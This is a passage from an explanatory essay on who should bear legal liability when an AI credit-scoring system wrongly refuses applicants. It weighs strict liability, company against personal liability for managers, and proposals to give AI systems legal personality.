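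This differs from *strict liability*, under which the lender would have to compensate every wrongly refused applicant even if it had taken reasonable care. Applicants would not have to prove that the lender was at fault. Petrin opposes strict liability as a general rule because the dangers of AI vary so much between uses, but he accepts that it may suit particular applications. Credit is a plausible candidate, since the lender can estimate its error rate and build the cost into its prices. However, other borrowers would bear some of that cost, and the lender might stop accepting applications from people whose incomes its system often misreads.

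Petrin expects AI to speed up a shift from managers' personal fault to the company's own liability. As systems do more of the work, fewer harms will be traceable to a particular manager's decision. Managers would instead oversee systems, processes and controls, and courts would judge them on that oversight, if they judged managers personally at all.

Companies, unlike executives, cannot go to prison or lose their careers. If the lender pays the fine, an executive who increased profits by cutting reviewers may decide that the risk was worth taking. The record on corporate crime supports this concern. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied about 300 agreements that American prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014, and found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases. In 2017, Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million to settle bribery charges in the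 United Kingdom. Two years later, the Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation without charging any individuals.

But personal liability also has a poor record, as the senior managers regime and the certification rules show, so a shift to company liability would give up less personal deterrence than the objection assumes. Lawmakers can also combine the two, requiring the company to compensate applicants without proof of anyone's fault while keeping a named manager answerable for specific omissions, such as failing to commission the audit. Deferred pay would give executives a personal stake in problems that emerge three years later.

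According to Board Agenda, Montagnani and Passador propose that directors keep the protection of the business judgment rule only if they can show that they engaged critically with AI tools and documented why they relied on them. This would give directors a strong incentive to ask questions, but it would not directly benefit a refused applicant.

### Why not make the AI liable?

Some scholars would fill the remaining gaps by giving AI systems *legal personality*, so that victims could sue the system itself. Legislatures could do this, just as they let companies own property and appear in court. Petrin thinks the gaps are too rare to justify doing so. Harm usually results from a company's failure to design, test, choose or supervise the system properly. The exceptions are unforeseeable harms that occur despite reasonable care, and offences that require intention or knowledge that nobody had.

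He also sees practical problems. A court would have to decide what counts as care or intention in an AI system, and how to punish one. The companies behind the system could use the new legal person to avoid liability, much as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. It is also unclear whether victims would recover more, because courts can already order the people and companies that control an AI system to hand over its assets. The lender's system would have no money unless the lender gave it some, so an applicant who won her case against it would still depend on the lender to pay her.
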